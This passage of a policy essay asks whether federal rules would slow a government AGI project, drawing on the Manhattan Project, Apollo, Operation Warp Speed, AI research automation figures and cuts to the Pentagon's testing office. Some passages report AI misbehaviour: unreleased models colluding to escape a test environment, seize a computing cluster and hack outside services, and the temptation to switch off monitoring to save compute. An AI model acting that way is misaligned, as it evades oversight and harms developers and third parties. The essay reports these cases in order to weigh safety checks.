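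Enrico Fermi's case took much longer. He had come from Italy, and the Army and Navy were reluctant to clear people like him. He had worked on chain reactions since 1939 but could not take a full part in the atomic work until 1943. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb* (2012) explains that Bush used such cases to argue for a separate security system for that work.

Groves was much stricter about need-to-know rules than about hiring. A June 1943 agreement named the people who could exchange data between Chicago and Los Alamos and listed topics they could not discuss. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this secrecy had kept scientists from seeing a way to produce bomb material and delayed the project by 18 months. Szilard disliked the rules and could not know what would have happened without them, so his figure is probably too high. But Arthur Compton, who ran the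 Chicago work, also worried that the rules were slowing the scientists.

The rules also failed to prevent leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and American agents did not discover this until after the war. A determined government can therefore keep or even tighten a rule that slows its own scientists if its leaders think the rule protects them.

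Some exceptions ended with the emergency. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, when Groves handed the project to civilians, he warned his successor that he had hired people whose loyalty he doubted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then set a stricter standard. In the Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves said he read the law as forbidding officials to weigh a person's usefulness against a possible danger. On that reading, he would not have cleared Oppenheimer in 1954.

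That act governs nuclear secrets, so it would not usually apply to AI research. For most other secrets, the president can override the normal process. On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim top secret clearances, lasting up to six months, for White House staff whose background checks were unfinished. He could presumably do the same for a few hundred researchers.

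### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

President Kennedy proposed landing people on the Moon on 25 May 1961, and NASA did it on 20 July 1969, at a cost of about $25 billion in the dollars of the time. NASA moved quickly while still using competitive bidding. It invited bids for the main spacecraft in July 1961 and chose North American Aviation only four months later. Private companies did most of the work, and Congress let NASA fill a few hundred senior posts outside the normal pay scales.

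Apollo is weaker evidence about the pace an AGI race might demand, since Kennedy's deadline left more than eight years, enough time for NASA to recover from a serious accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met the deadline. A project only a few months ahead of its rivals would lose much more from such a delay.

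Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, was faster still. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. Officials committed roughly $18 billion, mostly to private companies, rather than trying to run the science themselves. They paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if its vaccine succeeded.

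The programme deserves only part of the credit. Moderna had started testing its vaccine on people two months before the announcement, using methods that researchers had worked on for years. Sanofi and GSK, which had a federal agreement worth up to $2.1 billion, got weak results in older adults and missed the first wave of vaccinations. Because the government had backed several companies, it had other vaccines to use when that one was delayed.

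In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes the same approach. He wants to build an automated researcher that could fit ten years of AI progress into one. He is certain that good coordination would produce it within a year, but gives no evidence for that timeline. He also reports that a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly. He treats their doubts as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project is not feasible, but the opinions of 11 people are too little evidence for that conclusion.

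Advance payment would probably speed up AI less than it sped up vaccines. Vaccine companies needed a guaranteed buyer before they would risk money on factories, but AI companies already have paying customers and investors who fund enormous data centres. Federal money could still pay for things that customers don't want, such as protection against foreign spies.

### A crash programme that failed

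In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative to create machine intelligence for military use. Japan had announced its own ambitious computer programme, which added to the urgency. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years and set specific goals, including a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

DARPA was already one of the least bureaucratic agencies in Washington, and it paid universities and companies to do the research. But by 1987 the programme's self-driving vehicle could follow a road only at about a cyclist's pace, and that year DARPA began cutting the work on machine intelligence. The programme helped build faster computers and some useful planning software, but it missed its main aim because nobody yet knew how to make machines see and reason well enough. Easier contracting could not have solved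 that problem.

An AGI project would start from a better position than Strategic Computing did, because AI companies already have methods that keep producing more capable models. But if those methods stopped working before AGI, the project could look much more like Strategic Computing than like the Manhattan Project.

### The exemptions available today

A president could combine several legal tools, and together they cover most of the rules that would slow an AGI project.

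| Tool | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Civil service hiring and the legal caps on federal pay | Clearances, oversight by the sponsoring department and the need for yearly funding |
| Other transaction agreement | Most purchasing rules and many protests | Funding delays and security approval |
| Extraordinary contracting power | Limits on changing contracts, paying in advance and covering unusual hazards | Open competition and spending limits |
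| Urgency exception | Open bidding, normally for contracts of up to a year | Funding delays and a written justification |
| Top-priority "DX" rating | Waiting behind a supplier's other customers | Shortages, and factories abroad |
| Special act of Congress | Almost any limit set by ordinary law | Scarce skills, unwilling staff and the time needed to pass it |

The extraordinary contracting power comes from Roosevelt's wartime order but is narrower. An order reproduced in the U.S. Code (2014) lets the Pentagon make contracts without following much of ordinary contract law, within the money Congress has provided. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a president gave the Department of Veterans Affairs the same power, according to a text on Justia, a legal website. But under a current federal regulation, *Limitations on exercise of authority*, officials cannot use this power to skip open competition.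 They would have to use the urgency exception for that.

A DX rating, which officials can issue under the Defense Production Act, is the closest modern equivalent of the AAA rating. It would put the project's orders for American-made goods ahead of everyone else's. It would help less with chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones and the Act does not bind them. Nvidia, as an American company, might still have to supply the government first from its existing stock.

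Congress could remove the most difficult obstacles, including the pay caps, and has done so before. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 9592* cites a wartime law that allowed one agency to hire temporary help without regard to civil service and pay laws. In 1941 Congress took less than two weeks to pass the act that ended competitive bidding for war contracts, but it had just seen an attack on American territory. AI has not produced that kind of unity. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported in September 2026 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

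A president who wanted to move fast would probably work through contracts and existing companies, because this would require the fewest new laws. If officials used these tools well, a reasonable guess is that purchasing rules would add one to three months to a major order. Hiring senior researchers as federal employees would still be very difficult.

### Would a national AI laboratory be quick?

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* shows how far one of these exemptions goes. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center, the legal name for most contractor-operated laboratories, to test AI models, help write technical standards and advise on export controls.

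Before the laboratory could open, Commerce would have to take these steps:

1. Show that no existing laboratory could meet the need, and that the government has enough expertise to judge the work.
2. Publish at least three notices over 90 days and invite comments.
3. Send the plan for review by the White House budget office.
4. Choose an operator free of conflicts of interest, and sign an agreement lasting no more than five years.
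5. Secure steady funding, which may depend on Congress.

Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The Commerce Department, for example, published the first notice for its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and had an operator for it in September 2014. At that pace, a laboratory announced today would open in mid-2028. Los Alamos opened about five months after the Army chose its site. Most of the modern steps come from regulations that the administration writes, so a determined president could shorten the process. Officials could also give the work to an existing national laboratory and save most of the 18 months.

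Money is a bigger problem than the wait. The laboratory could legally offer high salaries, but it would still need someone to fund them. The Federation describes a prototype with dozens of researchers, for a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and a full laboratory. It compares the full version with the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded centre with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person for everything, including equipment and offices. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, $130 million would pay for about 100 people and no computers.

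The Federation hopes that freedom to publish and an important mission would attract researchers anyway, and it points to people who have left industry for universities at much lower pay. That may be enough to staff a testing laboratory, but an AGI project would need far more people and might have to forbid them to publish.

Oversight can also restore some of the friction that the contract removes. The Federation notes complaints that the Energy Department has micromanaged its laboratories. At Commerce, federal agencies would request work, and the department would have to approve their requests. The Federation expects the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to judge the new laboratory's work. Congress has not yet made that center permanent by law, although a House committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*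 (2026).

The proposal is good evidence that a government could escape its own pay rules. But the Federation's laboratory would mostly study models that companies had already trained, so the proposal is weak evidence that a government could build AGI this way.

### Does AGI meet the conditions for speed?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed had several advantages besides flexible rules, and an AGI project would have only some of them.

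All three projects had a clear target: a bomb that explodes, astronauts on the Moon, and a vaccine that protects people in a trial. Researchers still argue about what would count as AGI, and Chessen and Martell compare it to a general-purpose technology that is valuable in many fields, unlike a bomb with a single use. A government project could still make progress by aiming for the next improvement, as the companies have done rapidly without agreeing on a definition. But a vague target would make it harder for officials to notice a failing project, and easier for them to add aims of their own.

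The successful projects also had willing staff. Many of the physicists feared a German bomb, and DuPont's managers thought they had a patriotic duty. AI researchers' support would probably depend on the project's purpose and on who was president.

In 1942 the government could find much of the expertise it needed in universities, and industrial companies supplied the rest. Oppenheimer could list the physicists he considered essential and recruit many of them within months. Most experts on training frontier models now work for a few companies, and the government would have to go through those companies to reach them. Laye traces nearly all the leading teams back to OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

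The biggest difference is the private market. In 1943, no company could hire physicists to build atomic bombs for paying customers, and the Manhattan District's personnel history lists national wage controls that limited what any employer could offer. NASA had a near-monopoly on work that could put people on the Moon. Warp Speed faced a private market and succeeded by leaving scientists in their companies and paying the companies. This suggests that a government would move fastest on AGI where it took the least direct control, but it would then have less power over safety.

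### Stopping and building

A government can stop work much faster than it can organise it. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced on the same day as the June 2026 order that it would "abruptly disable" the two models. To obey a stop order, a few managers have to switch something off. They know what the order requires, and officials can threaten them with fines or prison if they refuse.

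Threats are much less useful for getting research done, because officials cannot order someone to have a good idea. Even with the president's backing and wartime powers, Groves had to persuade DuPont and give up his plan for uniforms. The Army did fill many junior posts at Los Alamos with drafted soldiers who had technical training, but it never found a way to force the laboratory's leading scientists to do their best work.

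Keeping work stopped is harder than stopping it for a day. Anyone can see that a public model is offline, but a company could continue training another one inside its own data centres. A long halt would therefore also require some state capacity, including inspectors who understood what they were looking at. Legal authority is another problem, because a company that objected might win in court. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after an OpenAI system was involved in a hacking incident, members of the House proposed a law to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

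A government that is bad at building AGI could therefore still halt it, and a president who wanted more time would not need slow purchasing rules to get it. It is less clear whether anyone would give the order in a project organised for speed. Groves told everyone on the bomb project to bypass their superiors and telephone him if anything threatened to delay the work by even a day. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have emergency channels through which technical staff as well as leaders could trigger a pause.

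## Would automated AI research remove the brake?

Pay caps, slow hiring and clearances delay a project because it needs people. If AI systems did most of the research, which could happen within a few years on present trends, a government could run a laboratory with far fewer people, and these obstacles would matter much less. But the government would still have to buy chips and electricity to run the AI systems, and officials would still have to agree on who was in charge.

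### A reason for governments to wait

jhallard's essay on nationalising a laboratory mostly warns that coercion would wreck the lab by driving out its researchers. But it also argues that this protection against coercion may not last, because the companies are trying to automate as much of their own work as they can. jhallard expects support, operations and finance jobs to shrink first, followed by software engineering, and doesn't know whether AI can replace the core researchers.

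As the staff shrinks, a few executives make more of the decisions, and governments can influence executives by demanding board seats, replacing a chief executive or threatening managers with personal liability. None of these methods works well on hundreds of researchers who can each leave. According to jhallard, a laboratory that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee automated research is more like a defence contractor.

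A government might therefore gain most by leaving the AI labs alone for now. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and considers it perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run, but notes that officials face political pressure to act immediately.

The company also gets stronger while the government waits, which the essay mostly leaves out. IFP warns that automated research could open a wide gap between the models a company uses internally and those everyone else can use. If a company had much better AI than the government, it might be harder for the government to coerce after the wait than before. The last few researchers could also keep a lot of power. jhallard suggests there may be 50 people whose judgement nobody can reproduce, and each would be harder to lose than a researcher is today.

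Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, made a shorter version of the argument in June 2026. Cowen had claimed that the government could not nationalise the AI companies and then run them effectively, and Curran replied that a state could soon run the laboratories without their present staff. This is a good answer if Cowen meant that researchers would leave, but a weaker one if he meant that officials would choose bad projects or let politics interfere, because they could do both with an automated laboratory.

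### How much of the research AI does now

Whether Curran is right about "soon" depends on how fast AI research is being automated. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised.

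According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic got this figure by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

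Anthropic's own model produced the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The company promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect on the speed of progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

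In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't fully check its reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

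IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks had shown no acceleration as late as August. METR's results may differ because METR was able to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

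METR's estimate then changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. That is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI.

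They used several methods:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the methods start from METR's estimate and would fail if that estimate were wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%. Because the model was so wrong about the present, its forecasts for next year are shaky. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a later target, March 2028, for an automated researcher that would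 still work under human supervision.

Some evidence suggests AI is getting better at the judgement jhallard thinks may be irreplaceable. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. IFP describes a week-long project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Two people are a very small comparison group, and choosing the next experiment is easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years.

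The year 2028 seems a reasonable guess for when a laboratory will need only a small fraction of its present researchers, though 2027 or 2031 would not be surprising. If it happens in 2027, a government recruit could arrive too late to matter. At current average times, someone who started the federal hiring process today and then went through a top secret clearance would begin classified work in November 2027.

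### Which kinds of friction would remain?

| Friction | Effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay caps | Much weaker | A few dozen people could fit within the existing exceptions |
| Slow hiring | Much weaker | The laboratory can start another copy of a model in minutes if it has the chips |
| Staff clearances and citizenship | Weaker | Fewer people need access, but losing one essential non-citizen hurts more |
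| Buying compute | As strong or stronger | Chips now do the researchers' work as well as train the models |
| Electricity | As strong or stronger | More AI researchers use more power |
| Security approval | Possibly stronger | Models change faster than officials can approve them |
| Disputes over authority | About the same | Courts, Congress and rival agencies keep their powers |

The change is clearest in pay. The law would still allow about 335 specially paid posts, far more than a staff of 50 would need. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 50 people would cost about $65 million a year, which a contractor could cover without drawing much attention from Congress.

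Automated research would make the rules for buying equipment matter more, because a laboratory that wanted more researchers would order more chips. Those rules would in effect govern its hiring. jhallard notes that new chip orders take months or years to arrive, while moving existing data centres to another laboratory can take weeks if that laboratory can use them. A government in a hurry would therefore probably take capacity from other companies before buying its own. It could do little to increase the electricity supply in that time.

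Security approval could become the most awkward of these. Authorisation to operate commonly takes months, so if the laboratory produced a better model every few weeks, each would be obsolete before officials approved it. They could instead approve the process once and let the models change within it, but they would then be trusting models that nobody had examined individually.

They would also have to decide what an automated researcher may read. Letting it read every compartment of secret information would defeat the purpose of separating them, but confining it to one would give it the same blind spots as a human engineer in that compartment.

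More money or better models would not settle who is in charge. IFP wants the White House to give each agency a clear role in AI policy. A president could do that with an order, but an agency or company that disagreed might still go to Congress or the courts.

The remaining delays would also take up a larger share of the project's time. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

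Suppose a government project takes 12 months to produce a new model, with eight months spent on research and four waiting for chips and approvals. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls to 4.8 months, and waiting rises from 33% of that time to 83%. In this example, automation would make the government project faster than today's laboratories but still leave it well behind a private rival that had the same AI and didn't have to wait.

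### Could AI do the paperwork?

The same models could also help officials by drafting requirements, comparing bids, filling in security documents and summarising clearance applicants' files. GenAI.mil already gives Pentagon staff access to such tools.

In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their ordinary work for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that staff finished some writing tasks faster, but it found no solid evidence that the department had become more productive. Models are much better now, so these figures probably understate what AI could do for an office today.

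A larger problem is that much of the delay in government is waiting, and faster drafting would not shorten the minimum bidding period or the roughly two-year wait for a budget. AI could help most where officials spend a long time reviewing a file, as with clearance decisions. Even there, an official has to accept the blame for a bad decision and may not want to sign off after a five-minute review. Losing bidders could also use AI to write more protests.

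### What a month of delay costs

The faster research moves, the more progress a project loses with each month of delay. If purchasing rules delay a major order by three months and work stops completely during that time, a project moving at twice the pace of 2024 and early 2025 loses six months' worth of progress at that earlier pace. At ten times the pace, it loses two and a half years' worth.

The real loss would usually be smaller, because a laboratory waiting for new chips keeps using its old ones. But as each month of delay meant losing more progress, leaders would have a stronger reason to waive rules. They might be right to skip a bidding period, but they might also skip a security review that had seemed acceptable when it set the project back by a month of ordinary progress.

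### Fewer people who can refuse

Employees can slow a laboratory on purpose, and some have tried. Google's staff helped end its work on Project Maven in 2018. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Anyone giving a dangerous order today has to consider that staff might refuse it, resign or tell a journalist.

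An automated laboratory would have fewer such people. Suppose each person who knows about a serious danger has an independent 1% chance of reporting it outside the laboratory. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% with jhallard's 200 researchers and about 14% with 15 executives, who may be the ones who gave the order. Real employees influence each other, and one determined person can be enough, but a smaller staff still makes it easier to keep the danger secret.

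The AI systems might refuse instead. In jhallard's scenario, Claude turns down military requests because of how Anthropic trained it. But whoever controls the training can try to remove the refusals, and in an automated laboratory that would take far fewer willing people. It would also be unsafe to rely on the models to report each other. IFP describes a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services.

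People already review very little of what AI agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and human reviewers see only the 50 or so most urgent.

Outside evaluators could replace part of the lost check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But evaluators also depend on the developer's employees. METR learned much of what it knows by interviewing Anthropic's staff, and it could publish only what the company allowed. In a classified government project, officials could keep the whole report secret.

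## Would unplanned slowness make AI development safer?

A government project that automated most of its research would still have to wait for chips, security approvals and decisions about who was in charge. These delays would probably make AI a little safer, because people working on safety could use some of the time. A planned pause of the same length would improve safety much more. Federal rules slow safety work along with everything else, and a government in a hurry is likely to waive them first for the work it cares about most.

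### The case for slowness

Doubling the staff on alignment research doesn't halve the time it takes, because each step depends on the one before. Researchers have to notice that a model misbehaves, work out why, try a remedy, and then check that the model hasn't just learned to hide the problem. If federal rules stretched 12 months of capability progress to 18, a safety team of the same size would have 50% longer to prepare for each new model.

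Some researchers think there is already too little time to reduce the risks from new models. Commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, said that at the current pace a model that significantly raises the stakes will appear every couple of weeks. Carroll worries that efforts to reduce the risks will not keep up. Institutions outside the laboratories are even slower. Banks and hospitals need months to fix software that a new model can attack, and legislatures need years to write laws.

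A federal project would also give more people a chance to object. Government lawyers, budget examiners, inspectors general and congressional committees could all ask what a training run was for. Few of them would understand the models as well as the researchers do, but a reckless decision will be harder to make when a director must justify it in writing to several offices than when a chief executive has to convince only a board.

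A government project would also face less pressure to release models. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor safety results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes users promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also lost a launch just before its annual developer conference. A public laboratory that sold nothing would have no customers to lose, and it could study a worrying result for months.

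One advantage of friction over any planned pause is that nobody has to choose it. The letter's signatories say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI comments that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Purchasing rules would delay a project even if everyone in charge wanted to race.

### Public ownership as a limit on training

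Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to slow AI in a different way. They argue that a public owner could "limit AI training resources based on cost and benefit to the public", whereas the companies now compete to train ever larger models, partly to impress investors. If the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each company in two. One part would develop products as a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the other would run the computing as a regulated utility.

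Their main reasons are waste, environmental harm and democratic control. They want AI that is useful to society and call the pursuit of AGI fanciful and antisocial, so the agency they describe would not pursue AGI. Someone worried about catastrophe might still welcome the result, since an owner who sees no public benefit in a huge training run has no reason to fund it.

But a public owner would have to choose this limit, and could choose otherwise. The commission that advised Congress in 2024 wanted a federal programme to race to AGI. The limit would also apply only to government-owned laboratories. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service pay and let dissatisfied ones leave for any private laboratory that could still afford them. Those terms would cause friction, and senior alignment researchers might be among the first to leave.

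### What the delay would hold up

| Rules on | Capability work they slow | Safety work they slow |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | Recruiting people to train larger models | Recruiting people to test them |
| Purchasing | Chips for the next training run | Chips for testing and monitoring |
| Security approval | Putting a new model to use | Replacing a faulty model with a repaired one |
| Classification | Sharing methods between teams | Showing test results to outside experts |

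Chips are a good example because monitoring models takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use as they work. A project with a fixed number of chips could therefore get about 20% more work out of its models by switching the monitoring off. That would become more tempting the longer the project waited for its next order of chips.

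Unplanned slowness could also delay repairs. If a model already in use turns out to help attackers, a company can replace it within days, while a federal project might need a new authorisation for the repaired version. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period for new models but makes an exception for this case. An auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the decision. Agencies can also make emergency exceptions to ordinary approval rules, but someone has to request one and someone else has to take responsibility for it.

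Classification would make outside help harder to get. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the models had been trying to get a high score and had no longer-term scheme (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This finding is useful because score-seeking and long-term scheming need different remedies. In a top secret project, an outside investigator without a clearance would typically wait about eight months for one before seeing the evidence.

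Officials probably wouldn't apply every rule equally, so safety research might not keep its share of the project's time. Groves got the top priority rating for materials that would otherwise have held up the bomb, and an AGI project's director would likewise ask for waivers where a delay hurt the schedule. The president would hear about a late cluster for the main training run, but might not hear about one for the testing team. Bureaucracy could then slow safety work more than capability work, making the project both slower and more dangerous than it looked.

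### Catching up afterwards

While a delayed project waits for a cluster, chipmakers bring out better chips, and researchers inside and outside the project find better training methods. When the cluster arrives, the project can therefore take a larger step than it would have taken before. AI researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. annawang's proposal lets developers keep training a model during the waiting period, partly to avoid an overhang.

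Suppose better chips and methods together triple what a given budget can achieve each year, and a project normally trains a new model every six months. Each model then has about 1.7 times the effective computing power of the last. If a contract dispute makes the project skip two models, the next one comes 18 months after the previous one and has about 5.2 times its effective computing power. In this extreme case, the project is back on its original path, but its testers have never seen the two skipped models.

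A real project would catch up only partly, because laboratories learn a great deal from training each model and need computing power to find better methods. It would catch up more after a shortage of chips than after a shortage of researchers, because researchers without enough chips could still collect ideas to use when the chips arrived. A project with too few researchers would have fewer ideas of its own, although it could still copy what others publish.

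The timing of a delay also matters, because researchers learn most about dangerous behaviour from models capable of it. Six months spent studying such a model are more useful than six months spent waiting for one. Most delays caused by rules, such as those in finding a site, clearing staff and signing the first contracts, would come at the start of a project, when its safety team had the least to study.

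### Waiting and checking

A delay is a check only if someone uses it to examine the model and can change what happens next. A late purchase order holds up a harmless model and a deceptive one equally, without anyone learning more about either.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives an example of a check. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It hopes to work towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, though it admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. Such a rule would stop runs that lack evidence of safety while adding little delay to the rest.

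annawang's waiting period falls somewhere between. The developer would register a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The clock runs whatever the tests find, unless lawmakers choose a version of the rule in which the wait ends only when the model meets some condition. Even the simple version has an advantage over a slow purchase, since the developer already has the new model and, apart from training it further, may use it only for safety tests.

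The distinction matters because a government could lose its checks and keep its delays. The Pentagon has recently come close to this.

### The Pentagon's testing office

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, after the Army had developed its Bradley armoured vehicle for years without a complete test plan. The office reviews the armed services' plans for testing new weapons, checks that the results support the services' conclusions, and reports to Congress each year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

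On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. He expected this to save $300 million a year, and argued that the office was doing redundant work that made it harder for the Pentagon to deploy the best weapons quickly. In November he described his wider policy in a speech that Scanlon quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

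Published staff figures for the office differ, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, then 45 by September 2025 |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | Not published |
| Whole office, including military staff | About 94 | 46 |
| Contractors | 100 to 200 | Few or none |

The first two rows differ because 20 posts were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The third comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, whose figure of 46 consists of 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. Its closeness to the 45 civilian posts that existed after the office regained some is a coincidence. The magazine's starting figure of 94 is lower than the number of civilians alone and may come from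 an older count. The unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, probably because the other 37 belonged to units that the order abolished. On the most consistent measure, the office lost 76% of its civilian posts at first and 64% after the partial recovery.

GAO's review, published on 30 June 2026, found that by February the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track. The order only partly explains why it oversaw so few, because fast-track programmes fall outside its formal mandate. But the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, and after the cuts it had far fewer people to do so. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires.

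The total number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. (GAO's table shows 173 as the number after the removals, though Breaking Defense gives it as the number before them.) Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The remaining staff had more programmes each, often in fields they didn't know, and GAO found particular gaps in electronic warfare.

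GAO also found that bureaucracy was slowing the testers. When the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, the testing office had trouble accessing test data for about two months. It also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. An AGI project's evaluators would depend on the same kinds of contracts and rooms.

GAO identified risks, but its auditors did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed. Such a case could take years to emerge. Former officials disagree about the cut. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, predicted that the smaller office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considered the office valuable but burdensome, and thought some reduction might make sense because its scope had grown over the years.

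It is also unclear whether less testing will make weapons arrive sooner. GAO's annual assessment found that some fast-track programmes still ran late because they had started with technology that needed more time to develop. Another GAO review made 13 recommendations on testing policy, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven. The recommendations would involve testers earlier and have them test in repeated cycles, according to Particle.news' *GAO Presses Pentagon to Overhaul Weapons Testing Policies to Speed Delivery*.

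Bureaucracy gave the office a little protection. Layoff rules stretched the reduction over months and six separate notices, while the contractors, whom the rules didn't cover, had a week. A stopgap budget law then halted layoffs across the government in November 2025.

### Do governments in a hurry drop checks first?

The testing office is one case, chosen because it fits the worry so well, and there are good counterexamples. Operation Warp Speed was under enormous pressure to deliver a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, but regulators still kept AstraZeneca's American trial on hold for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill. In October, over the objections of White House officials, they asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data from after the last dose. NASA also stopped crewed flights after the Apollo fire, despite Kennedy's approaching deadline.

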